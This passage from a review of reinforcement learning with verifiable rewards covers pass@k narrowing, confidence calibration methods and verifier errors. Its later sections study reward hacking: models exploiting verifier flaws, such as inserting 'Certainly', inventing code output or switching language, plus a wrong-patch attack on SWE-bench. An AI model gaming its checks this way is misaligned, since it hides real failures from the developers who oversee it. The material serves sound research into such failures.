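where d is a demonstration drawn from the correct attempts and β is the strength of a penalty for leaving the original model. The ratio compares how likely attempt y is with and without the demonstration. Two correct solutions keep their original proportions only if the demonstrations support them equally on average.

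In the baker's problem, suppose a demonstration makes its own method three times as likely and leaves the other accepted method unchanged. The sound method is used in 60 percent of the demonstrations, and doubling the 8 is used in the other 40 percent. Without the penalty, the ratio of the sound method to doubling rises from 1.5 to 1.5 × 3^(0.6 − 0.4), or about 1.87. In practice the teacher usually changes along with the student, so the effect can repeat.

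The researchers compared this method with GRPO on four sets of multiple-choice science questions. These are the averages, in percent, over three runs:

| Model | Training | Pass@1 | Pass@16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | GRPO | 71.9 | 83.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | Self-distillation | 72.7 | 78.7 |
| Olmo-3-7B-Instruct | GRPO | 62.0 | 84.0 |
| Olmo-3-7B-Instruct | Self-distillation | 69.1 | 75.5 |

Self-distillation gave better single answers but gained much less from repeated attempts. But multiple-choice questions exaggerate the value of variety, because 16 random guesses among four options will include the right one 99 percent of the time. A higher pass@16 may therefore mean only that a model's answers vary more.

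A second experiment is less open to this objection. The models had to write out a path through a graph to one of two targets, and several routes led there. In training, some routes were shorter than others. In one test, Nicolicioiu and colleagues cut the routes to one target, so a model that had learned only a few routes would often fail. Self-distilled models almost never solved these graphs, even with many attempts. Using more varied demonstrations from other models did not help.

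They also found that *entropy*, which measures how evenly a model spreads its probability over possible next tokens, is a poor guide to this kind of narrowing. On the science questions, the self-distilled models had higher entropy than the GRPO models but lower pass@16. Entropy can be high because a model varies its wording, even if it always takes the same approach.

*Beyond Imitation* (2026) compares the text of responses directly and reports that self-distillation generally made a 4-billion-parameter model's responses to the same prompt more alike than GRPO did, especially in biology.

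Part of the effect depends on how training measures the gap between student and teacher. *One Symptom, Three Levers* explains that the KL divergence can be computed in either direction. The forward direction pushes the student to cover everything the teacher might write, while the reverse direction lets it settle on one of the teacher's options. In experiments on chemistry questions, *Divergence controls entropy in distillation* (2026) found that the reverse direction collapsed entropy and damaged performance, and that a different choice could offset the loss. In *The Choice of Divergence*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) propose a similar change for RLVR.

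### Whether training extends what a model can solve

The fall in pass@k started a dispute about whether RLVR teaches models to solve new problems or only makes them more reliable on problems they could already solve. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models before and after RLVR in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models did better with one or a few attempts, but the original models overtook them as the number of attempts (k) grew. On the Minerva benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model led its trained version by about 9 points at 128 attempts.

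They also found that the base model could solve nearly every AIME 2024 problem that the trained model solved. In a second test, which used only two problems, the base model gave the trained model's solutions a high probability, so it might well have written them itself.

To check whether the base model was guessing, Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems that each model solved. On GSM8K, the base model had at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. On AIME, where the samples were much smaller, the counts were five of six for the base model and four of six for the trained one. Programming showed the same pattern as mathematics, even though a program is very unlikely to pass a full test suite by luck.

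Sampling the trained model more randomly, until its entropy matched the base model's, did not close the gap. Adding a small penalty for diverging from the base model made pass@128 much lower, although such a penalty might be expected to protect rare solutions. By contrast, a model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 beat its base at every k, which is unsurprising because it had learned from a stronger model's solutions.

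Wen and colleagues responded with the measure that also requires sound reasoning, on which the trained model stayed ahead even at 1,024 attempts. Several papers in 2026 raised other objections. One of them, *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, argues that a model can solve new problems just by getting better at steps it can already do. If a solution takes 20 steps and the model gets each one right 70 percent of the time, it will solve the problem within 256 attempts only about 18 percent of the time. At 90 percent per step, it will almost certainly succeed. By this argument, whether an improvement counts as a new ability or a more reliable old one depends partly on the length of the problem.

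Suqin Yuan and colleagues looked at individual problems instead of averages. After every epoch of RLVR, they retested the problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts. Some became solvable, mostly early in training. A larger number of previously solvable problems became unsolvable, so a falling average can hide real gains.

This test has its own selection bias. A problem that the base model solves on average once in 500 attempts has a 60 percent chance of producing no success in 256. If the researchers tested the same untrained model again, the problem would have a 40 percent chance of looking newly solvable. To allow for this, Suqin Yuan and colleagues calculated how often chance alone would produce the observed change. A single success after 256 failures is weak evidence of improvement, because if the true rate has not changed, the success is equally likely to fall in either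 test. Five or more successes would all fall in the second test at most about 3 percent of the time.

They also trained a model only on problems where every attempt in the current group failed. Its pass@256 rose above the base model's on both difficult benchmarks, whereas training only on problems the model often solved could lower pass@256. With no successes to reinforce, training only made failed attempts less likely. This may have shifted probability to correct solutions the base model could already produce, so the gain need not mean that the model learned new methods.

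*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) accepts that standard RLVR has no good way to learn from problems it never solves, but argues that a suitable sequence of training problems can get around this. By the paper's test, the boundary of what the model can solve has moved if a previously unsolved problem becomes solvable with the same large number of attempts. If pass@1 improves but pass@k at large k does not, training has mostly moved probability among solutions the model already had.

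The sceptical view still has support. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) examines how models internally represent arithmetic errors and concludes that RLVR changes what a model tends to write without reshaping those representations. A survey, *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), takes the middle position that RLVR mainly sharpens a model's choices on problems it already solves, but may produce new behaviour on problems near the edge of its ability.

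Pass@k can't fully settle the question, because which problems count as solvable depends on the choice of k. A language model gives at least a tiny probability to almost any text, so with enough attempts it would write almost any solution. Even 256 failures in a row are compatible with a success rate of about 1 percent. In these experiments, "unsolvable" therefore means that correct solutions are too rare to find with the number of attempts used.

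A higher pass@k also doesn't show whether the model found a new method, used an old one more reliably, or guessed more widely. Distinguishing between these explanations requires reading the solutions, as Yue and colleagues did for a few dozen problems.

Pass@k is useful to a developer who can run k attempts and reliably recognise a correct one, because it shows which model will solve more problems. A fall in pass@256 may not matter at all to someone who gets only one answer, or who has no verifier to choose among many. But it matters a great deal to a developer who plans another round of search, because problems that the model no longer solves can't supply examples for the next training set.

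## Why confidence comes apart from accuracy

When a model's attempts at a problem become more alike, their answers agree more often, and people tend to take agreement as a sign that an answer is right. Training can increase agreement and other signs of confidence on new problems without making the answers more accurate.

### Three kinds of confidence

Researchers use the word "confidence" for three quantities. *Answer probability* is the probability the model assigns to the answer it wrote. *Agreement* is the share of repeated attempts that reach the same answer. *Stated confidence* is what the model writes about how sure it is of its answer, such as "90 percent sure". Words of doubt in the reasoning and a verifier's score for an attempt are separate from these three.

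Suppose five of eight attempts at the baker's problem leave out the sale and answer 36, so agreement on 36 is 62.5 percent. In each of those attempts, the model may give "36" a probability of 0.99, because the reasoning just before it has already reached that number. If asked how sure it is, the model may write "95 percent". Asking a different question can also change the measured confidence. Hedna, Strich and colleagues (2026) note in *Self-Calibrating Language Models via Test-Time Discriminative Distillation* that when a model is asked whether its answer is correct, the probability it gives to the word "True" is better calibrated than the confidence it states.

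A model is *calibrated* if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that 90 percent of the answers it gives with 90 percent confidence are right. To measure *calibration error*, researchers group answers by confidence and average the gap between each group's mean confidence and its accuracy. A model that is right 60 percent of the time and gives 60 percent confidence for every answer has no calibration error, but its confidence doesn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Researchers therefore also report *AUROC*, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, where 0.5 is no better than chance.

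*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) summarises earlier findings that models' next-token probabilities are well calibrated after pre-training, and that later training makes them much less reliable.

### Why successes alone cannot calibrate a model

Let q be the confidence that a model states, and let z be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. A common penalty for a bad statement is the squared error (q − z)², known as the *Brier score*. For a problem with acceptance rate p, the average penalty over all attempts is:

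p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q²

The expected penalty is smallest when q = p, so the best confidence to state for the baker's problem is 0.25. In a training set of successes, z is always 1, so the penalty is (1 − q)², which is smallest when q = 1, however hard the problem is. Any other penalty that favours honest probabilities gives the same result, because every answer in the training set is right.

No method of analysis can recover a model's acceptance rate from its accepted attempts alone. For any Z between 0 and 1, a model that follows the success-conditioned policy p₊ with probability Z and fails the rest of the time has acceptance rate Z, and its accepted attempts follow p₊. A model that solves a problem 1 percent of the time and one that solves it 99 percent of the time can therefore produce the same distribution of training examples.

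A developer who keeps every success and records how many attempts the model made can estimate its success rate on a problem from the number of examples. Two successes in eight attempts suggest a rate of about 0.25. If the developer keeps only one success per problem, the number of examples no longer indicates the rate. *Position* (2026) describes stated confidence as a model's description of its own expected behaviour and scores it against accuracy over repeated attempts at the same question, which requires counting the failures.

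Developers could also keep the model's stated confidence in the accepted attempts. Suppose a calibrated model states 90 percent confidence in half of its attempts and 30 percent in the other half. It is right 60 percent of the time, but three quarters of its correct attempts state 90 percent, so the average confidence in the training text is 75 percent. If fine-tuning teaches the model to state that average confidence on new problems without improving its accuracy on them, it will be overconfident by 15 percentage points.

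### How confidence can rise on new problems

When training sharpens a model's distribution over answers, answer probability and agreement between attempts can both rise while accuracy falls. Suppose that on a new problem the model gives one wrong answer 50 percent of the time, the right answer 30 percent of the time and another wrong answer 20 percent of the time. If training in effect squares these probabilities and rescales them, they become about 66, 24 and 11 percent. The chance that two attempts agree rises from 38 to 50 percent, but only because the most common wrong answer has become more likely, and the right answer is now less likely than before.

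Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* that such sharpening occurs in RLVR because the reward pushes a model to put all its probability on one correct trajectory. They argue that this extreme certainty then carries over to similar problems where the answer may be wrong. Their proof overstates the first step, because a mixture of correct trajectories earns the same reward.

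Confidence can also rise without a filter. Sumit, Jahan and Sadeque (2026), in *Temperature, Not Knowledge*, had Qwen3-1.7B answer 3,000 trivia questions, fine-tuned it on all its answers, right or wrong, and repeated this for five rounds. On 600 separate multiple-choice questions, accuracy barely changed, from 57.3 to 56.7 percent. But with a rescaling that had calibrated the original model's answer probabilities, the final model was overconfident by 4.9 points. Among the fifth of questions where the model was most confident, accuracy fell from 86.7 to 80.0 percent.

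In theory, training a model on its own unfiltered text should not cause this sharpening. The average update is Σ p(y) · ∇log p(y), which equals the gradient of Σ p(y), and that gradient is zero because the sum is always 1. Sumit and colleagues traced the sharpening to two departures from the theory. They had trained on each answer twice, and their sampling method left out unlikely tokens. When they removed both, the entropy of the model's generated answers stayed flat for five rounds, though they tested this combination only once. To attribute overconfidence to the success filter, a study therefore needs an unfiltered comparison with the same sampling method and number of training passes.

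It also needs to test the model on the same new questions before and after training, and report accuracy and average confidence separately. Calibration error alone can mislead because it falls whenever accuracy rises toward a confidence that was already too high.

### What happens after reinforcement learning

Most of the evidence comes from RLVR, not success-only imitation. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained Qwen2.5-7B on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several paragraphs. Ma and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics, as did two groups in September 2026: Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, and Fan, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Verbalized Confidence*. This table shows stated confidence before and after training in which nothing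 rewarded calibration:

| Study | Test questions | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Damani and colleagues | HotpotQA | 39.7 → 63.0% | 0.53 → 0.37 |
| Damani and colleagues | Six other data sets | 53.3 → 53.9% | 0.40 → 0.46 |
| Ma and colleagues | Five mathematics sets | 46.4 → 57.4% | 0.44 → 0.37 |
| Wang and colleagues | Eight mathematics sets | 59.3 → 64.2% | 0.34 → 0.32 |
| Wang and colleagues | Eight other data sets | 45.4 → 43.9% | 0.47 → 0.52 |
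| Fan and colleagues | Seven mathematics sets | 43.9 → 70.6% | 0.47 → 0.20 |
| Fan and colleagues | Four programming sets | 45.5 → 49.5% | 0.42 → 0.32 |

The error fell where accuracy clearly improved and rose where accuracy stalled or dropped, as we would expect if a model states high confidence almost regardless of the question. In the results of Damani and colleagues, the errors after training, 0.37 and 0.46, almost exactly match the shares of wrong answers, as they would if the model had stated 100 percent confidence every time. The AUROC of 0.50 in both cases also suggests that the model's stated confidence contained no information about which answers were right.

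Ma and colleagues also measured confidence from token probabilities. Average confidence on AIME 2024 rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98. Across the five mathematics sets, calibration error fell from 0.311 to 0.248 as accuracy improved, but AUROC fell from 0.796 to 0.749, so confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones less well. They also reported that a measure of overconfidence alone rose from 0.312 to 0.362. Both values exceed the total calibration error, which their formula doesn't allow, so they may have averaged over only the overconfident groups. Part of the rise could then come from a change in which answers fell into those groups.

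The evidence about agreement between repeated answers is less direct. Karouzos and colleagues' results on Olmo 3 imply that these answers agree more often after training, sometimes on a misconception.

### The nearest tests of success-only fine-tuning

Two experiments come close to measuring confidence after fine-tuning on successes, but both also gave the model information about failures. *Know When You're Wrong* (Xie, Liu and Yao, 2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-4B on seven tasks, using the model's own correct responses for mathematics and trivia. Average calibration error fell from 0.163 to 0.034, while GRPO and DPO on the same data made confidence less reliable. But the training data also included examples in which the model judged an answer with "Yes" or "No", and the confidence score on those tasks came from this judgement.

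Xie and colleagues explain the improvement by noting that fine-tuning matches a model's probabilities to the frequencies in its training data, which gives good calibration when the data are representative of the task. A set of successes isn't representative of how often attempts fail, so their argument doesn't apply to it.

Wang and colleagues tested a version of their method that trained Qwen3-8B only on correct responses, each paired with a confidence level for the model to state. Calibration error on mathematics fell from 0.34 for the original model to 0.17. However, they calculated each confidence level partly from the model's success rate on the question, so failed attempts still influenced the training set. A clean test would be to fine-tune on accepted attempts without these numbers and measure all three kinds of confidence on new questions.

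### Why stated values bunch

Models mostly state their confidence as one of a few high numbers. Wang and colleagues sampled ten responses per question from three models, and fewer than 5 percent of the responses stated a confidence below 0.5. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* cites the suggestion that models imitate how people express certainty.

Reinforcement learning has difficulty undoing this habit, even with a reward for calibration, because a model learns only from the numbers it writes. If it writes a number with probability π, the average update to that number's score is:

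π · (reward for that number − average reward)

Training therefore does very little to raise the probability of a number that the model writes once in a thousand attempts, even if that number would be the best choice. When Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with a calibration reward, eight attempts at a question still produced fewer than 5.3 different numbers on average. Accuracy was 39.1 points lower on a hard mathematics benchmark than on an easier one, but average confidence was only 9.7 points lower.

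Fan and colleagues identify another cause. Under a squared-error penalty, random variation in the stated confidence raises the average penalty by the variance. A model that alternates between 0.6 and 0.8 for the same answer has an average penalty 0.01 higher than one that always writes 0.7. Training therefore favours writing the same number every time for a given answer. In the experiments, different answers usually shared a number as well, although this effect alone doesn't require that.

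### Rewarding calibrated statements

Damani and colleagues propose *RLCR*, reinforcement learning with calibration rewards. The model states a confidence after its answer and receives:

z − (q − z)²

An answer given with 90 percent confidence gets a reward of 0.99 if it is right and −0.81 if it is wrong. A wrong answer given with 10 percent confidence gets −0.01. If an answer has probability p of being right, the model gets the highest average reward, p², by stating a confidence of q = p. Because p² grows with p, the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

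A logarithmic penalty can favor answers that are certainly wrong. A model that is right half the time and states 50% confidence would average 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19, but it could earn zero by giving a certainly wrong answer with zero confidence. The squared penalty avoids this because it can never exceed 1.

On HotpotQA, RLCR reduced calibration error from the RLVR model's 0.37 to 0.03 and accuracy from 63.0 to 62.1 percent. On the six other data sets, it reduced calibration error from 0.46 to 0.21 and raised accuracy from 53.9 to 56.2 percent. *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) also trained stated confidence with GRPO, and reports that calibration error fell from 0.383 to 0.049 while accuracy rose slightly.

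Other groups measured larger losses in accuracy. Fan and colleagues found that RLCR was less accurate than plain GRPO by 2.4 points in mathematics and 2.8 in programming. Ma and colleagues found a gap of 7 points on the small AIME 2024 test, but less than 1 point on average over five benchmarks when both models had to state their confidence. Just asking the GRPO model to state its confidence lowered its average accuracy from 60.4 to 57.4 percent, so some of the apparent loss from calibration training may come from the request itself.

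### Separating confidence from reasoning

Ma and colleagues argue that training for accuracy conflicts with training for calibration when a model is overconfident. Correct attempts tend to be the more confident ones, so making them more likely also raises average confidence, whereas calibration requires lowering it. Their method, *DCPO*, therefore uses separate rewards. The correctness reward affects only the reasoning and answer tokens, and the calibration reward affects only the tokens that state the model's confidence.

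The target for the stated confidence combines the attempt's correctness (1 if right, 0 if wrong) with the accuracy of its group. If two of eight attempts at the baker's problem are right and both parts count equally, the target is 0.625 for a right attempt and 0.125 for a wrong one. The combined target is still higher for right attempts, but it varies less than correctness alone.

On five mathematics benchmarks, DCPO reached 60.8 percent accuracy with a calibration error of 0.128, compared with 57.3 percent and 0.258 without the separation. One weakness is that the reward depends on the absolute distance between the stated confidence and the target, although the supporting theorem assumes a penalty that favours honest probabilities. If the model couldn't tell its right attempts at the baker's problem from its wrong ones, it would earn the most reward by stating the median target, 0.125, instead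 of the true rate of 0.25.

Fan and colleagues obtained weaker results with DCPO. Its calibration error in mathematics was 0.217, no better than plain GRPO's 0.199, though its AUROC was higher. Their own method, CREDO, reserves two tokens for high and low confidence and uses their relative probability as the confidence, instead of having the model write a number. Because this probability is continuous, training can adjust it directly by squared error. CREDO also gives more weight to attempts with surprising outcomes.

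In one run, CREDO reached 75.3 percent accuracy in mathematics with an error of 0.094, compared with 71.7 percent and 0.174 for GRPO. Without the extra weight for surprises, accuracy was 72.1 percent, so the weighting accounts for most of the gain. A separate confidence predictor attached to a GRPO model had an error of 0.106, so a developer can get much of the calibration improvement without changing how the model learns to reason.

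### Learning from failures without imitating them

*CalibSFT*, the method of Wang and colleagues, is the closest of these remedies to success-only imitation. The model attempts each question 50 times. The researchers replace the confidence stated in each attempt with the average of the question's success rate and the attempt's score, which is 1 if correct and 0 if wrong. If the success rate is 0.25, the new confidence is again 0.625 for correct attempts and 0.125 for wrong ones, and it averages 0.25 over all attempts. The model learns to state the new confidence after every attempt, but learns the reasoning and answer only from the correct ones.

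Because 61 percent of the new numbers were exactly 0 or 1, the researchers selected equally many examples of every value. This gives later reinforcement learning a wide range of numbers to work with, although the selected examples no longer have the right average for each question. These are the results for Qwen3-8B:

| Training | Accuracy, mathematics | Error, mathematics | Accuracy, other subjects | Error, other subjects |
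|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLVR | 64.2% | 0.32 | 43.9% | 0.52 |
| CalibSFT alone | 58.5% | 0.14 | 46.4% | 0.25 |
| RLCR | 65.3% | 0.14 | 44.0% | 0.31 |
| CalibSFT, then RLCR | 67.2% | 0.09 | 45.7% | 0.18 |
| DCPO | 64.7% | 0.12 | 44.0% | 0.32 |
| CalibSFT, then DCPO | 64.8% | 0.10 | 44.8% | 0.17 |

CalibSFT alone lowered mathematics accuracy by less than a point relative to the original model, but it made the model's stated confidence much too low on easy problems. On GSM8K, where accuracy stayed near 95 percent, calibration error rose from 0.03 to 0.31. Adding RLCR brought the error back to 0.03. In other subjects, CalibSFT alone brought average confidence closer to accuracy, but AUROC fell from 0.66 to 0.61, so confidence was worse at identifying mistakes. The method needs many attempts, and collecting them took about 147 GPU-hours, compared with about 9 for the fine-tuning.

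### When to say "I don't know"

A verifier that compares answers with a key rejects "I don't know" on every problem that has an answer. Exact success conditioning therefore gives that reply a probability of zero on the training problems. RLVR gives it the same reward as any other wrong answer, so a guess with any chance of being right has a higher expected reward.

A penalty for wrong answers changes this. Suppose a right answer scores 1, a wrong answer scores −w and declining scores 0. Answering then has a higher expected score than declining only if the chance of being right is above w/(1 + w), which is one half when w is 1.

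Another option is to discard answers below a confidence threshold. Discarding the least confident fifth of answers from Fan and colleagues' mathematics models would leave GRPO right on 91.5 percent of the rest and CREDO on 96.2 percent. Thresholds are less precise when many answers share the same confidence value. In programming, half of DCPO's answers had its highest value, so no threshold could separate them.

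Wang and colleagues looked for thresholds statistically guaranteed to keep the error rate among answered questions below a limit. In mathematics, with a 10 percent limit, a model trained with RLCR could answer 31 percent of questions, or 63 percent if it was trained with CalibSFT first. In other subjects, even with a 20 percent limit, none of the five calibration methods they tested let the model answer any questions. After CalibSFT, the same methods let it answer 17 to 23 percent, while a perfect ranking of answers would have allowed 55 percent.

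These tests use questions that have answers. If the baker's problem omitted the number of rolls per tray, no numerical answer would be correct, and a success filter would normally drop the problem. The model could learn to point out the missing information only if the answer key listed that as the correct response.

Damani and colleagues cite several 2025 studies, including one that introduced AbstentionBench, a benchmark of unanswerable questions, as evidence that reasoning models tend to make up answers more often than their base models. In their own training data, they removed one of the two necessary paragraphs from a third of the HotpotQA questions and both from another third. The model trained only for correctness still made errors consistent with near-total certainty, while the model trained with RLCR on the same questions learned to state confidence that closely matched its accuracy.

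## Verifier errors and how repeated training amplifies them

Most of the effects described so far can arise even if the verifier judges every final answer correctly, but real verifiers make mistakes. A *false positive* is a wrong answer or program that the verifier accepts, and a *false negative* is a correct one that it rejects. A right answer with unsound reasoning is neither, because the answer itself is right. Success-only training includes false positives among the examples the model imitates and leaves out false negatives.

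### How often verifiers are wrong

*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of verifier errors in RLVR. Success-only training uses the same kinds of verifier, so it faces similar error rates, although the effects on the model may differ. This table shows error rates for three mathematics verifiers. The last column is calculated for a model that is right in one attempt out of ten.

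| Verifier | Correct answers rejected | Wrong answers accepted | Correct share of the accepted answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based answer check | 10.4% | 0% | 100% |
| Language model as judge | 16.2% | 33.6% | 22% |
| AceMath-7B-RM, a model trained to score solutions | 39.2% | 2.0% | 77% |

The calculation uses the same odds rule as for unsound reasoning. The judge accepts 83.8 percent of correct answers and 33.6 percent of wrong ones, so filtering with it multiplies the odds that an answer is correct by about 2.5. AceMath-7B-RM rejects more than twice as many correct answers as the judge, but the training set it selects would contain a much smaller share of wrong answers. Its rates come from artificially corrupted answers, though, which may be easier to reject than a model's own mistakes.

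**Answer matching.** Programs that compare final answers by fixed rules mostly err by rejecting correct ones. In mathematics, at least 99 percent of the answers they accept are right, but they reject 7 to 14 percent of correct answers on average. On general science questions, they reject 42 to 65 percent. Results depend heavily on the settings. Four configurations of common checkers accepted between 53.8 and 95.2 percent of the same set of rewritten answers, all mathematically equivalent to the reference. Checkers also accept some wrong answers. For example, one accepts an answer that is off by one whenever the reference is 10,000 or more.

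Xu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *TinyV*, examined 226,000 answers that a widely used checker had rejected and found that 38.5 percent were correct. The false-negative rate, which is the share of correct answers that are rejected, could be much lower. A checker that rejects only 10 percent of correct answers would give nearly the same figure for a model that is right 86 percent of the time. Correct answers were most often rejected because they contained words, and next most often because of differences in formatting and notation. A success filter based on this checker would therefore lose many problems whose answers contain words, however well the model solves them.

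**Test suites.** Tests often err in the other direction and accept incorrect programs, because a program can pass a few tests and still fail on untested inputs. When researchers expanded the tests for HumanEval 80-fold, measured pass@k fell by as much as 28.9 percent. Adding tests can also introduce errors. In one project, 61.9 percent of the tests that a language model wrote to repair weak suites wrongly rejected the reference solution.

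**Proof checkers.** A checker such as Lean certifies that a proof establishes a formal statement, but it doesn't check whether the statement expresses the intended problem. Suppose someone formalises the baker's problem as "there is a number equal to 3 × 12 − 20". A valid proof can give "3 × 12 − 20" as the number, without working out that it is 16. Contradictory assumptions are worse, because any conclusion follows from them. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit of five formal benchmarks with 4,833 findings, including trivially true statements, unprovable statements and loopholes in the surrounding software. They also cite a system that translates answers into formal statements before proving them. Only 84.5 percent of the answers it accepted were right.

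A success filter concentrates these mistakes, because a trivial statement is easy to prove. If 2 percent of the statements are trivial by mistake, and the model proves all of those but only 5 percent of the others, 29 percent of the theorems in the training set will be misstated. These numbers are made up, but the share would also rise for any other set of theorems the model finds hard.

Language models that judge answers tend to accept too many wrong ones, and meaningless text can fool them. When a response was only a single symbol or a stock opening phrase, the average false-positive rate was 80.6 percent for Llama-3-70B, 14.6 percent for GPT-4o and 6.0 percent for o1. These are older models, but larger models were not reliably harder to fool. Combining nine leading judges was worth only about two independent votes, because their errors overlapped so much.

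A judge can also become less reliable as the model it judges improves. One judge without reference answers caught 68 percent of the wrong answers from a weak model but only 17 percent of those from a strong one. An error rate measured before the first round of training may therefore underestimate the rate in later rounds.

### Why more search finds more errors

More attempts make it more likely that the verifier will accept a wrong answer and that unsound reasoning will reach a right one. Gupta and Joshi report an attack on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software bugs. The attacker found a wrong patch that passed the tests on 18.4 percent of the sampled tasks with one try each, and on 28.5 percent with repeated tries.

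Similarly, when the verifier gives scores instead of a yes or no, the attempt with the highest score is likely to be one that the verifier overrated. Economists call this the *winner's curse*, after auctions in which the winner tends to be the bidder who most overestimated the prize's value.

Suppose that several attempts are equally good, and that each score equals the true quality plus independent, normally distributed noise. On average, the highest of 8 scores is then too high by about 1.4 standard deviations of the noise, and the highest of 100 by about 2.5. Choosing the highest-scoring attempt therefore gains nothing, even though its score makes it look much better than average.

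If true quality varies as much as the verifier's noise, half of the top-scoring attempt's apparent advantage is real. The best of 100 attempts then scores about 3.5 noise standard deviations above average but is about 1.8 better in true quality. A developer can estimate the real gain by scoring the chosen attempt again with a second verifier, as long as it doesn't share the first one's errors. Tree search selects this way at every step, so an overrated opening gets more continuations than its quality justifies.

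### How training amplifies a flaw

Independent noise favours different attempts each time, so it teaches a model little. The danger is greater when a verifier always accepts the same trick. Suppose that 1 percent of a model's attempts exploit a flaw and always pass, while honest attempts pass 40 percent of the time. After filtering, the exploit's share is:

0.01 / (0.01 + 0.99 × 0.4) ≈ 2.5 percent

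If the model learns this share as a general habit and applies it to fresh, equally hard problems, the next round multiplies the odds of an exploit by 2.5 again. This table follows the example for five rounds:

| Rounds of training | Attempts that use the exploit | Attempts that the verifier accepts | Problems actually solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 40.6% | 39.6% |
| 1 | 2.5% | 41.5% | 39.0% |
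| 2 | 5.9% | 43.6% | 37.6% |
| 3 | 13.6% | 48.2% | 34.5% |
| 4 | 28.3% | 57.0% | 28.7% |
| 5 | 49.7% | 69.8% | 20.1% |

A developer who watched only the acceptance rate would see steady improvement while the model's real performance halved.

The exploit's share grows faster when honest attempts fail more often. If the honest success rate rose from 40 to 50, 60, 70 and 80 percent over the five rounds, the exploit's share would reach only 13 percent. If honest attempts passed just 5 percent of the time, a single round would raise it from 1 to 17 percent. If the developer reused the same problems and the model fitted the accepted attempts exactly, the share would stay at 2.5 percent in later rounds. Amplification over many rounds therefore requires a habit that carries over to problems the model can't yet solve reliably.

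In an experiment that Gupta and Joshi describe, six models first imitated a teacher's solutions, of which a similarly small share, 1.2 percent, exploited the verifier. During reinforcement learning, two of the six began to use the exploit within 100 steps, and their true performance collapsed. Of eight models that skipped the imitation stage, two also learned the exploit, but their performance stalled instead of collapsing. Keeping only the teacher's solutions that really solved the task removed the inherited exploit.

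### When errors only slow training

Random errors are much less harmful than a repeatable exploit. If the judge in the first table made its mistakes at random, each round would multiply the odds of a correct answer by 2.5. Under the same assumptions as the exploit example, a model that started at 10 percent accuracy would reach 22 percent after one round and 91 percent after five. With random errors, the odds improve whenever the verifier is more likely to accept a correct answer than a wrong one.

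Similarly, the average learning signal in RLVR is proportional to the verifier's acceptance rate for correct answers minus its acceptance rate for wrong ones, a difference that statisticians call *Youden's J*. In theory, verifier errors slow learning if J stays positive, prevent it if J is zero, and make the model worse if J is negative. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi cite, researchers reversed the rewards on 40 percent of the questions. Qwen2.5-7B still improved from 4.8 to 72.0 percent on MATH-500, compared with 75.9 percent when all the rewards were correct.

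The theory doesn't fit every model. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30 percent of the rewards were reversed, although J was still 0.4. Random errors can also lower the final result if the developer trains for a fixed time or penalises the model for moving away from its starting point. In a programming experiment, false positives did more harm than false negatives at the same J.

A model's score can rise even when the verifier doesn't work. Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained 21.4 points on MATH-500 when trained with random rewards, compared with 29.1 with correct ones. Other model families gained little or got worse with random rewards. Researchers disagree about the cause. Qwen may have already seen the test problems, since it could reconstruct 54.6 percent of them from the first 60 percent of their text.

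### Systematic errors under control

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, studied systematic errors by adding them to an exact verifier. They used RLVR to train Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. Training lasted up to 500 steps, each with 64 new problems and four attempts per problem. With the exact verifier, accuracy rose from about 20 to 90 percent. The added errors had very different effects:

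| Added error | Effect on true accuracy |
|---|---|
| Random acceptances or rejections | Slower learning, similar final level |
| Rejecting correct answers in a common format | Slower learning, similar final level |
| Rejecting correct answers in English | Longer delay |
| Accepting answers close to the right number | Stalled below the normal level |
| Accepting anything that contains "Certainly" | Stalled below the normal level |
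| Accepting anything that contains "python" | Collapsed almost to zero |

The false negatives did little lasting harm because the models could avoid them and still solve the problems. When the verifier rejected English, Qwen learned to answer in Chinese. OLMo inserted repetitive English words that confused the language detector. But if a verifier rejected every answer in some subject, the model would have no successes to learn from in that subject.

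The two keywords had different effects because rewarding them led to different behaviour. A model rewarded for "Certainly" put the word at the start and still did mostly correct arithmetic. A model rewarded for "python" wrote code in the middle of its answer and then invented the output. Gupta and Joshi report final accuracies of 64.3 percent for "Certainly" and 0.6 percent for "python", compared with 85.6 percent for the exact verifier.

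Egashira and colleagues then repeated the experiment with many three-word phrases as triggers. They measured how common each phrase was before training and whether attempts containing it were better or worse than average. Common phrases caused collapse when they went with wrong answers and a stall when they went with right ones. Rare phrases that went with wrong answers usually became rarer and did no harm.

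That last result is an exception to the amplification example, in which even a rare exploit always grows. One possible reason is that honest attempts at these sums soon succeeded about 90 percent of the time, so an exploit offered little advantage. Training on correct answers may also have suppressed the phrases before they were rewarded often.

The verifier's initial error rate was a poor predictor of the final results. The verifier made fewer errors at first when it accepted near misses on only one side of the right answer than when it accepted them on both sides. But the final results were worse with one-sided acceptance, especially for OLMo, probably because the reward taught the model to overestimate or underestimate.

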